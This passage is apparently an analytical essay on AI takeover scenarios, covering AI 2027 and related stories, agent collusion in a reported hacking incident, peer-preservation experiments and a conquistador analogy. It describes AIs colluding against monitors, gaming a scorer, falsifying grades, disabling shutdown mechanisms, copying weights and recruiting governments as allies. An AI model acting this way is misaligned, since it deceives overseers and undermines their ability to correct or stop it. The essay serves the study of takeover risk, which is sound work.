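This method avoids the main weakness of the contest between Agent-4 and Elara-3, because nobody has to decide which of two AIs to believe. It probably wouldn't work on Agent-5, which understands its own mind far better and would be more prepared for the questions. Even with Agent-4, the researchers can use the method only because the committee has already voted to slow down. Officials could require less evidence for an investigation than for a shutdown. An official who puts the risk at 12% may not be able to justify giving up her country's best model, but she can easily justify questioning it for a few weeks.

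## Why do the AIs stay united when the humans do not?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers defeat Agent-4 by questioning its copies separately until their stories conflict. Humans in these scenarios rarely manage to divide an AI this way, because AIs cooperate with their own copies and sometimes even with rival AIs that want different things. Governments are easier to divide because they don't trust one another enough to work together to stop a misaligned AI.

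In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a general reason to expect AIs to stay united. He argued that superintelligent AIs could make agreements that humans couldn't join, because humans can't reason reliably about such an AI's code. He expected that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

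Kokotajlo thinks AIs could win even while competing with one another, much as the conquistadors did while fighting among themselves. If he is right, a pact between AIs makes takeover easier but isn't necessary.

### Copies of one model

Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, but the story mostly treats them as a single character. That makes sense if their goals concern the world at large. For example, if every copy wants more AI research done, none cares which copy does it. But if each copy wants a high score for itself, their goals conflict, like those of two runners who both want to win the same race.

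The copies also need a way to communicate. Agent-4's copies share a memory, and the researchers are able to catch them lying by locking it. Copies that cannot communicate can still guess what the others would do, but it is hard to keep a complicated lie consistent by guessing.

Even selfish copies of an AI might cooperate because they are alike. Suppose two AIs would each gain by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be worse off if both did it than if neither did. An AI facing an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to reason as it does, so if it chooses betrayal, it will probably be betrayed. *Liquid intelligence*, an essay on the website LessWrong, offers this as one explanation of why AI agents cooperated in a real hacking incident in July 2026. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is sound, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The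 argument also gets weaker as the copies acquire different information and jobs.

Unity is harder to explain between an AI and its successor than between copies of the same AI. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, then hands over most of its power. Gatlen, in a long response to the scenario, doubts that Agent-4 would be so willing. It has about a month to give a more capable AI the right goals, which its own makers failed to do. Gatlen's intuitive estimates are a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 would succeed and a 21.3% chance that it would at least believe it had. An AI that doubted it could succeed might deliberately work slowly on its replacement, which would give humans more time.

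Delaying Agent-5 would be risky for Agent-4 too. OpenBrain might notice, or DeepCent might catch up, and Agent-4 would then lose its chance to shape what came next. Gatlen accepts that outside pressure would eventually force Agent-4 to build it. Agent-4 probably wouldn't need to be certain about Agent-5, only to prefer it to whatever OpenBrain would build otherwise.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

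The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how real AI agents behave when they discover one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on a message board that one of them had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

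Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that started the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its work to a newer agent with more. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. The agents also developed their own rules for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs.

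Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had not expected the agents to make sacrifices for each other. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes how some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, often after other agents pressed them to. Agents also helped with projects that didn't advance their own tasks, though a selfish agent would have left that work to the others.

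This fits the scenarios fairly well. Each agent had its own task to pass, yet hundreds worked together without anyone telling them to. But their interests overlapped a great deal, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. The incident doesn't show what they would have done if only one of them could pass.

The agents were not completely united either. Gizmodo (2026) mentions a few "conscientious objectors" among them. Roughly 500 agents used the board but didn't join the attack. Most of these were not objectors, since Wijk and colleagues say the vast majority of the agents using the board at the time did join. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable, so the finer details could be wrong.

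The cooperation may have been a habit from training. Developers train models to divide work among helper agents, and Redwood Research suggests that this could make a model inclined to coordinate with any agent it meets. If so, the agents were less dangerous than Agent-4, because developers can train a bad habit out of a model. A model that is secretly pursuing its own goals will plan further ahead and try to protect those goals from retraining.

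Cotra is more worried. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks a later group of agents might hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models and try to make them loyal to the group, which is the problem Agent-4 faces with Agent-5. She says the agents in July weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, so they had not yet needed to keep a secret together for long.

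The agents ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, so the members of such a group do not have to be identical copies. But OpenAI developed both models and had probably trained them on much of the same data with similar methods. An American and a Chinese model might have less in common, and their developers might have given them opposing instructions.

### A merger between rivals

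The AI Futures Project's scenario has the most detailed account of two rival AIs joining forces. DeepCent has its own AI, Deep-1, study the stolen weights of Agent-4. Deep-1 runs a few copies of Agent-4 out of sight of the company's monitors and talks with them. The two AIs have different goals, but each expects to end up powerless against the United States if it acts alone.

Each of the two AIs would do best to cooperate while that was useful and then desert the other as soon as it could win alone. They try to prevent this with something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work side by side in every part of DeepCent's research, so that neither can easily carry on without the other.

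Suppose the two AIs have a chance *J* of taking over together, and one of them would receive a share *s* of the gains. If it deserted, it would have a chance *A* of taking everything for itself. It should stay as long as

*s* × *J* > *A*.

In late November, the AIs put their joint chance of takeover at 10%. They later agree to divide their part of space two to one in favour of the Chinese AI. If they would divide the gains from a takeover the same way, the partnership is worth about 6.7% of everything to the Chinese AI and 3.3% to Agent-4. Neither should desert unless its chance of winning alone is higher than its own figure. The merger is meant to keep *A* low for both.

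For this to work, the AIs must understand each other's research well enough to notice sabotage. They must also hide the arrangement from DeepCent's staff, which is easier because Deep-1 already runs the company's security. The hardest requirement is that each AI must keep something the other needs. Agent-4 contributes ideas for better algorithms, and once Deep-1 has learned them, Agent-4 can't take them back. Within weeks, Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent freezes Agent-4's copies.

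The merger itself doesn't last long. Veld argues that the partnership survives because neither AI can ever seize power alone. That is plausible, but it means that fear of the United States is now holding them together, as it might hold together two human governments. The Chinese AI gets twice as much space because it no longer depends on Agent-4 for its daily work, has more computing power, and has the trust of the Communist Party.

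Kokotajlo says that before reading Veld's scenario he hadn't thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs would deal with each other in these circumstances. *AI 2027* covers its own pact between AIs in a few sentences. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in the same position, and they agree to support each other's interests against humans. The story doesn't explain how either could check that the other was keeping its word.

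Gatlen thinks the plot fails here. In early 2028, DeepCent-2 is slightly better than humans, while by the middle of the year Agent-5 is far beyond them, so DeepCent-2 would have little hope of noticing if Agent-5 were cheating. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer less or stay away.

A weaker AI can still do a lot of damage. Gatlen suggests that DeepCent-2 might get China to threaten American labs or bomb data centres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down. Agent-5 therefore has good reason to offer DeepCent-2 a deal in exchange for its silence. Gatlen estimates a 69.9% chance that DeepCent-2 would have enough influence to make a deal worthwhile, assuming that negotiating had no downside.

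Veld's version gives the weaker AI, Deep-1, the further advantage of having Agent-4's weights, so it can run copies, test them and look for signs of bad faith. But American experts had similar access and still got ambiguous results. Deep-1 may be better at this than they were, but it isn't clear that it is good enough.

### Consensus-1 as an enforcer

A partnership that lasts only while neither side can win alone could end at any time. In December 2027 of Veld's scenario, Elara-3 may soon be able to defeat the other two AIs, and there is a smaller chance that those two will develop decisive weapons. Either side would then want to abandon the agreement between them. The three AIs therefore design Consensus-1, a new AI that will enforce it. Veld compares this to citizens who accept a government stronger than any of them because it will stop their neighbours from stealing.

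The AIs first have to build a mind that will reliably carry out a written bargain. *AI 2027* says this is impossible today but would be easy once somebody could align a superintelligence at all, because a developer who could make one follow a company's rules could also make it follow a treaty. Each party must also make sure that the others haven't hidden anything in the design. Even at the end of 2028, the AIs in Veld's story are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will give them their shares.

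Consensus-1 must then run on most of the world's AI chips, or somebody could build a stronger AI elsewhere. Veld's AIs want new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and expect to need nearly a year to make enough of them. Until the first ones arrive, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast cables between the remaining processors. They also have to search for hidden data centres and watch for biological weapons. So for several months the bargain between the AIs depends on cooperation between human inspectors from rival countries, although these stories portray humans as bad at cooperating. All the AIs advise the humans to keep to the treaty.

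Gatlen objects that a model's values are spread through its whole network and may be very hard to extract and put into another. Gatlen thinks it 90.1% likely that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this accurately with its own values. The objection is stronger against *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 inherits a mixture of both its parents' goals, than against Veld's version, where Consensus-1 mainly has to enforce a division of territory. This is because two AIs could agree on a border without understanding what each wanted to do on its own side.

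As an alternative, Gatlen proposes a lottery, which would avoid the need to combine two sets of values. Suppose a fight would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of ending up in control and DeepCent's AI a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that its rival does. This would double each AI's chance of winning. But the loser would have to accept deletion, and no stronger party exists to enforce the agreement.

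### Would models from different developers protect each other?

The closest experiments test whether a model will protect another model from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from American and Chinese developers routine office tasks, such as grading another AI agent's work. Doing the task honestly would have led to that agent's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the agent without being asked, by giving false scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the agent's weights to another server. In some conditions this happened up to 99% of the time.

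In one example from the supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a Gemini model was told to move only files updated in 2025 or later before a server closed. The weights of another Gemini agent dated from 2024, so the model changed the date on the file and moved it too. It then explained this in its report to the user, which a conspirator would have avoided.

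These results are better evidence about copies than about rivals, because the other agent normally belonged to the same model family. Some tests in the follow-up study pair a Gemini model with a Claude agent, or the reverse, but the other agent is only a name, a record of past cooperation and a file of weights. It can't make an offer or break a promise, so a model's willingness to save it shows little about whether two rivals could make a deal.

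According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested two explanations. The models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or they might feel something resembling "AI solidarity". *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, helps to choose between them. It repeated the main tests on five models and found the same overall pattern. For four models, it also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

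This is evidence against solidarity among AIs, at least in current models, which seem reluctant to cause anyone's removal, human or AI. However, Agent-4 and Deep-1 cooperate because each calculates that it will do better with a partner, not out of loyalty. A test of kindness towards a colleague can't show whether a more capable model would make the same calculation.

### Could humans set the AIs against one another?

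The simplest way to divide the AIs is for one of them to side with the humans. Elara-3 and Clymer's Claudius both accuse the misaligned AI in their stories. Veld points out that having more companies in the race makes it more likely that at least one will build an aligned AI, though it also makes a misaligned one more likely.

Humans can then help the AI they trust. The American government sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3's developer, and Elara-3 eventually overtakes its rivals. But an aligned AI has to ask permission and obey the law, while Agent-4 can concentrate on the attacks that are hardest to defend against.

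Elara-3 tells the White House about the secret offer to divide the universe, which the other two AIs keep from their own governments. One honest AI is therefore enough for some humans to learn what the AIs are negotiating. But Elara-3 also helps design Consensus-1 and hide the division of space from nearly everyone else, so an aligned AI doesn't stop the AIs from making a deal without most people knowing.

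Humans might try to turn one misaligned AI against another by rewarding it for information. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 would be an excellent informer because it is the only one that really understands what Agent-5 is doing. But the reward would have to be worth more to it than its share of the pact, and it would have to believe that humans would keep their promise. If it revealed that Agent-5 was plotting, humans would probably suspect DeepCent-2 as well and shut it down. American officials would also have an obvious reason to distrust a Chinese AI that told them to switch off their best model.

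Governments could make an offer to an AI informer more believable by agreeing in advance to protect its interests, perhaps by storing its weights safely and giving it some resources later. They would then have to keep that promise to an AI they had good reason to fear. Agent-5 could promise DeepCent-2 more than governments could, although DeepCent-2 might trust Agent-5 even less.

Yudkowsky replies that playing AIs against one another stops working once they are advanced enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave like a single agent. If he is right, the method might work on Agent-4, whose separated copies contradict one another, but fail on Agent-5, which by mid-2028 has completely subverted a monitoring system made up of its predecessors and its own copies.

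Developers can already make it harder for weaker models to coordinate. In July, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but they left each other messages through a shared system for installing software. Closing such channels would help whatever the agents' goals were. A monitor from another company might also help, since it is less likely to share the goals of the model it watches. But if models are lenient even towards human employees, such a monitor may still hesitate to report something that would get another model shut down.

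## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show?

As far as anyone knows, no AI has tried to turn one government against another, so real examples have to come from human history. Clymer and Kokotajlo both cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small groups of Europeans took over large regions with only a modest advantage over the people they attacked, and that a modestly superior AI might do the same.

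A few months later, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used the conquistadors, who won without godlike intelligence or technology, to argue against the view that an AI would need such advantages to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. That view assumes the AI starts out in a laboratory with few resources.

### The argument

Kokotajlo's case rests on four claims about the conquests:

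1. Small expeditions took control of large regions within a few years, though they had a tiny fraction of the resources of the states they attacked.
2. Their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not by much.
3. They knew very little about these regions when they began.
4. They were fighting among themselves for much of the time.

He concludes only that such conquests are occasionally possible, which would make takeover by a small AI less implausible than people sometimes think.

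Kokotajlo argues that technology alone wasn't enough to conquer Mexico. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He doubts that the warriors would have succeeded, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that they would have lacked the "strategic and diplomatic cunning" that the Spaniards had learned from earlier conquests.

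An AI following the conquistadors' example would not need an army of robots. Kokotajlo pictures one group of humans with AI advisers defeating another group, after which the advisers somehow turn out to be in charge. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote five years later, has a similar plot.

### The three campaigns

The figures for the campaigns come mostly from Kokotajlo's essay, which he based on Wikipedia articles.

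| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at the landing in 1519; about 1,000 at the final assault in 1521 | 168 in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the final assault | Some of the Inca generals, and puppet emperors | Several local rulers |
| Opponents | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final assault | An empire much bigger than the Aztecs' | Richer and more populous states, some with more cannons than he had |
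| Plague or civil war | Smallpox, from 1520 | Both | Neither |
| Result | The Aztec capital falls in 1521 | Spanish control is complete by 1572 | Portugal holds several strategic ports |

In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés had between 80 and 200 allied warriors for every Spaniard. The Aztecs therefore lost to a large coalition rather than a small force, and the Spanish ended up in charge even though they were the coalition's smallest member.

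Pizarro had fewer men and relied more on deception. He told the Inca emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him for months before killing him. A later emperor, Manco Inca, began as a Spanish puppet but escaped and led a revolt. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

The case of Afonso is weaker than Kokotajlo suggests. Kokotajlo writes that by 1513 Afonso had completed a plan to seize the Indian Ocean's key ports. But according to the historian Roger Lee de Jesus in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (2021), Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Melaka in 1511, failed to take Aden in 1513, and took Hormuz only in 1515.

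De Jesus also shows how much the sources can exaggerate the odds. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about a hundred Portuguese held the Indian city of Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. He puts the attackers at about 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130. By his figures, the attackers outnumbered the Portuguese by less than 40 to one, rather than 800 to one, even before counting the troops that Cochin supplied.

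The Portuguese advantage depended heavily on ships. In 1547, a later governor landed about 1,800 men near Broach to fight some 5,000 under the sultan of Gujarat. The sultan's army retreated, and the governor called off the chase when he realised it was drawing his men away from their boats. The sultan would not fight close to the river.

The advantage didn't last long either. China captured Portuguese guns, copied them with some success and used the copies when it defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1522. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that the kingdoms around Cochin had acquired more than 130 cannons bearing his king's coat of arms. An AI with a modest lead would face the same problem, as Agent-4 does when Elara-3 overtakes it within weeks.

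### Was the advantage modest?

The technological gap was clearly wider in the Americas than in Asia. Armies in Europe and Asia had used iron weapons and cavalry for some two thousand years, while Aztec and Inca soldiers had never faced either. After Kokotajlo's talk, someone suggested that Spanish armour had been close to a godlike power. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had exchanged it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spanish expedition also came close to destruction several times.

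He tested some of his other claims more carefully. Before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the two American conquests, he wrote down what he expected to find. He later published the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He now thought horses had mattered most, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. The small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory.

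The results supported his theory about cunning less. He had been 65% confident that he would find the Aztecs had some diplomatic disadvantage, but he judged the answer unclear. The Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he reached their territory. Their disadvantage was mostly military. For example, they did not know how to fight at night and never quite learned to stop cavalry with pikes.

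The Spaniards' advantage was experience. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. This complicates the comparison with AI, because an AI would presumably have no experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might serve the same purpose. It might, but the conquests can't show this, since the conquistadors were no more intelligent than their opponents.

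### How much did disease matter?

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that the essay said too little about disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed a huge share of the people of Mexico and Peru, while most Spaniards had some immunity. If disease decided the outcome, the conquests illustrate the danger of engineered pathogens, which U3 also uses, and we can learn little from them about alliances.

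Kokotajlo responded by adding a caveat that his conclusion held at least in times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct.

Kokotajlo's best evidence is the order of events in Mexico. Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived. The revolt that drove him out came after his men massacred Aztec nobles while he was away. Smallpox then killed people on both sides, including prominent leaders of his main ally, Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%.

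A 10% chance is enough to support the claim that such conquests are occasionally possible. But it would also mean that Cortés would have failed nine times out of ten without the epidemic, so dropping the caveat entirely seems to go too far.

Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the weak*, counts disease in the Americas among the main reasons for European expansion and denies that Europeans had any general military superiority at the time. StrategyPage's review of the book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, adds that Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas and elsewhere gained mostly small coastal footholds. Kokotajlo's three cases fit this pattern. Cortés and Pizarro took empires during epidemics, while Afonso took ports without one. But Afonso wasn't trying to conquer whole empires, so his case doesn't show that he would have failed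 to do so.

Disease may also have affected what happened after the war. Tlaxcala supplied far more soldiers than Spain, so it could have hoped to be the dominant power afterwards. But over the following decades, more Spaniards arrived while epidemics kept killing their allies. Kokotajlo had expected, with 60% confidence, to find evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control. He probably found none, but he admits he may have forgotten to look by the time he reached that part of the book.

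### The allies' own war

Kokotajlo's essay describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs when Cortés took shelter there in 1520. The archaeologist David Carballo gives a different account in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The Tlaxcaltecs had stayed out of the empire for decades. They fought Cortés's men when the two sides first met in September 1519, and joined them only afterwards, contributing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

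Matthew Restall, a historian of the conquest, takes this further. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native peoples pursued their own political aims, and the conquest was in many respects a civil war between them. In the words of SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the Tlaxcalans "exploited the Spanish" to destroy the Aztec empire. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, published in Times Higher Education, a critic complained that earlier historians had already debunked many of the myths Restall attacks. This complaint is about his originality, and it makes the general picture look more secure.

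Both sides had reasons to exaggerate their part. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, Spaniards' reports deliberately understated the number of native troops, and Tlaxcalans answered with a pictorial history in which they save Cortés's life. Carballo describes another Tlaxcalan history that shows local people greeting the Spaniards with turkeys, although other sources record a battle. Its makers wanted privileges from the Spanish king and wanted to look as if they had always been loyal. A map by the neighbouring Otomi people shows bearded horsemen beheading the locals.

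The war destroyed the Tlaxcaltecs' old enemy, as they had hoped, but they misjudged the peace that followed. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually collected taxes and left other cities' politics and religion alone, whereas Spain intended to rule directly. Carballo thinks this is why the allies expected a different outcome. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

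This makes recruiting allies look easier for an AI. It would only have to find governments that already wanted help, without inventing a grievance or deceiving anyone about the enemy. Agent-4's letter works this way, since its claims about American power are mostly accurate. A government could check all those claims and still make Tlaxcala's mistake of assuming that its new ally would behave after winning as victors usually do.

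But an ally with aims of its own can leave, as some cities that joined Cortés later did. When he fled to Tlaxcala in 1520 with a beaten army, the Tlaxcaltecs could probably have killed him. They had, in effect, the off switch that Agent-4 promises its hosts, but they didn't use it because they still wanted his help against the Aztecs. A government hosting an AI would have the same reason to leave it running while the government's rival remained dangerous, and after the rival's defeat it might be too late to switch the AI off.

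The conquests are therefore a good precedent for only some kinds of divide-and-rule. Cortés recruited one side of an old conflict that he had not started, and according to SuperSummary's guide, the local peoples were so divided that they could never plausibly have united against him. Veld's story is much closer to what happened in Mexico than Clymer's war plot, in which U3 has to provoke a war between governments that had just agreed on limits to AI. U3 also stays hidden, while the Tlaxcaltecs knew whom they were helping.

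### How a small force grows

In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A would-be ruler needs to look like the leader everyone else will end up following, because people prefer to join the winning side. He can start small, since each victory brings allies for the next battle.

A commenter on the talk compared this to an epidemic, in which a disease either dies out or spreads through much of the population. To use invented numbers, suppose each ally brings in 0.8 more on average. Recruitment will stop at about five allies, including the first. If each brings in 1.2, there will be about 32 after ten rounds, and the number will still be rising. A slightly better offer, or slightly more frightened neighbours, could determine whether recruitment stops at a few allies or spreads across most of a continent.

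This supports Kokotajlo's view that an AI need not be overwhelmingly superior to take over. It also means early resistance could be very effective. If a few governments refused the AI's offer and did well, each government that accepted might bring in fewer than one other on average, and the alliance would stay small.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only cases that suited him. All three conquerors came from one small part of Europe within about thirty years, which would be a strange coincidence if they had just been lucky. He had also never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar case, and went looking for one.

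The prediction counts as some evidence, but a search for successful conquerors will turn some up even if most attempts failed. Estimating how often such ventures succeed would require a list of attempts, including the failures. When someone asked about failed conquistadors after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men. Only four of those who marched inland are known to have made it back.

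Kokotajlo answers that the Aztec and Inca empires were the only great empires in the Americas, so the others had nothing comparable to conquer. This is fair, but it narrows the lesson, because both empires had an emperor to capture and tribute systems to take over. A critic of *Predictions questions about conquistadors* pointed out that the Spaniards did much less well against the Maya, who were already more fragmented and therefore more resilient. Division gave the invaders allies, but it also meant that no single victory could complete the conquest. The modern world has nearly 200 states and no single ruler, so an AI that had captured one government might still have most of the world left to take over.

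Europeans in Asia often succeeded without fighting. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* attributes their early expansion partly to local allies but especially to their deference towards powerful states. An AI could also defer to humans while they have power over it. Agent-5, for example, is helpful and obedient as long as the American government can switch it off.

Historians also dispute the speed of the conquests. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires very quickly. Kokotajlo replied to a similar criticism that a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This definition is sensible and close to the usual idea of an AI takeover. By this standard, though, Peru did not fall in 1532, because Manco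 Inca still had a serious chance of expelling the Spanish years later.

### Cortés and an AI compared

An AI would start with several advantages that Cortés lacked. He depended on an interpreter, Malintzin, and learned about Mexico as he went, while an AI would know the language and history of every country it approached. It could also talk to all their governments at once and offer each one different terms. Its copies would probably cooperate better than the conquistadors did.

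On the other hand, Cortés's men could feed and defend themselves for a while, but an AI without robots needs people to supply its electricity and replace its chips. The Spaniards also claimed to represent a powerful king overseas, and Kokotajlo thinks this may have been crucial in getting rulers to receive them. An escaped AI has no such backing, so it would have to impress governments by what it could do for them.

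Few modern states resemble the cities that paid tribute to the Aztecs. Brazil and India trade with the United States and sometimes resent its power, but they don't pay it tribute. Tlaxcala is a better comparison, because it was an independent state that feared a stronger neighbour. Iran and Russia might see themselves that way, and even a friendly country could start to if it thought American superintelligence would soon end its independence.

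However, joining an AI would be riskier than joining Cortés. The Aztecs could attack Tlaxcala, but a nuclear power could destroy a country in an hour for hosting a dangerous AI. A modern government also has more to lose if the alliance fails, and it can ask the United States for help instead of joining the AI.

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that many classic arguments assume an AI could take over very easily. An AI that might lose has a harder choice. Cortés risked defeat anyway, and *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* suggests he did so because another Spaniard might have conquered the Aztecs first if he had waited for Spain to grow stronger in the Americas. AIs that expected stronger rivals might also attack too early, as Agent-4 and its Chinese ally do with only a 10% chance of success. Humans would then have a good chance of defeating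 the first attempt.

People facing an AI takeover would also have more warning than the Aztecs had. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs could have secretly watched the Spaniards in Spain and Hispaniola twenty years earlier, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him. But people sometimes accept help from those they know to be dangerous. Agent-4's hosts have all heard the American government's warning. The Tlaxcaltecs had fought the Spaniards and still preferred them to the Aztecs.

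## Which takeover stories do without dividing humans?

Cortés needed Tlaxcala as an ally because his own force was far too small to beat the Aztecs. Many stories of AI takeover include no such ally. In some, the AI prepares in secret until it can beat everyone at once. In others, people competing with one another hand over control bit by bit, and no AI plans the outcome.

### Secret preparation and a sudden strike

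The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic outline in *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers first build a "seed AI" that can help improve itself. It gradually takes over most of that work and becomes far more intelligent than people. It then makes a long-term plan and hides its intentions so that the programmers don't shut it down. Once it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide, it carries out the plan openly.

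Bostrom gives this AI "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The AI therefore has little need to divide its opponents, because even a coalition of every government on Earth would be weaker. It could set governments against one another, but the outline doesn't require it. It does have to worry about the programmers who could switch it off early on, and it deals with them by seeming harmless.

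MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) follows Bostrom's order of events. The AI acts covertly until it is confident a first strike will succeed. Anything visible it does before then will probably be to "sow chaos or otherwise distract key actors." A war like the one in Clymer's story would fit that description, but only as a distraction from the real preparations.

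Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a fuller story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* summarises the plot. An AI called Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and gets copies of itself out. It then creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. Sable uses these to become more intelligent, and its robots and nanotechnology eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

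The virus gives people an urgent reason to trust Sable with more machines, as rivalry with China does for Agent-5. But Sable's plan would work better in a united world than a divided one, because every government could pool its computers to look for a cure and let Sable lead the search. The danger for Sable is that governments working closely together might also find out where the virus came from.

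### A few days of confusion

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is mostly about hacking, but its AI does divide people. During an experiment at a company called MoogleBook, the AI reads about "Clippy", a fictional AI that turns on humans to make paperclips. It decides that it might be Clippy and starts acting like it. It escapes through a badly coded website, makes several hundred million dollars by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency, and uses the money to rent computers. Then it finds a bug in the Linux operating system and takes over about a billion devices.

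Within a few days of the escape, researchers have started to analyse the new worm. Clippy's copies attack them on social media and fake offensive posts that sound just like their victims, whose employers don't believe their denials. When some people suggest that the worm is responsible, others assume they are making excuses.

One copy of Clippy can write a reply every second, so it can keep 3,600 people arguing if each gets an answer about once an hour. At that rate, the campaign would need fewer than 300 copies to occupy a million people. Clippy then invents a personal ideology for every heavy internet user and tries to make presidents paranoid. Meanwhile, the researcher who started the experiment gets little work done because of online arguments about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal.

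This gives Clippy more time, and it needs several days to train a much more capable successor, Clippy2, on the devices it has taken over. On Wednesday, a few people realise what the worm is. On Thursday, they start to shut down parts of the internet, but Clippy2 is ready that day. If security researchers had worked together from Monday, they might have begun the shutdown early enough to interrupt the training. They probably couldn't have got rid of Clippy, because some infected machines would always have remained.

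Clippy also benefits from human failings that it didn't cause. An American government AI called LevAIthan notices the danger and tells its overseers to "push the big red button." The managers who read this lack the authority to do that, so they rerun the analysis to make sure. Before they finish, Clippy destroys LevAIthan's computers with hijacked drones and makes it look like an attack by environmental terrorists. Later, some governments call the internet shutdown a Western provocation and fight it, and nothing in the story suggests that Clippy gave them this idea.

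### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could win even against a united world. He summarises the superpowers Bostrom describes but doesn't think an AI would need them. He thinks AIs no more capable than people could win if there were enough of them and they worked together.

The argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will still have the computers afterwards and can use them to run copies. Suppose training takes *T* arithmetic operations and each copy needs *r* operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the computation that went into training could run

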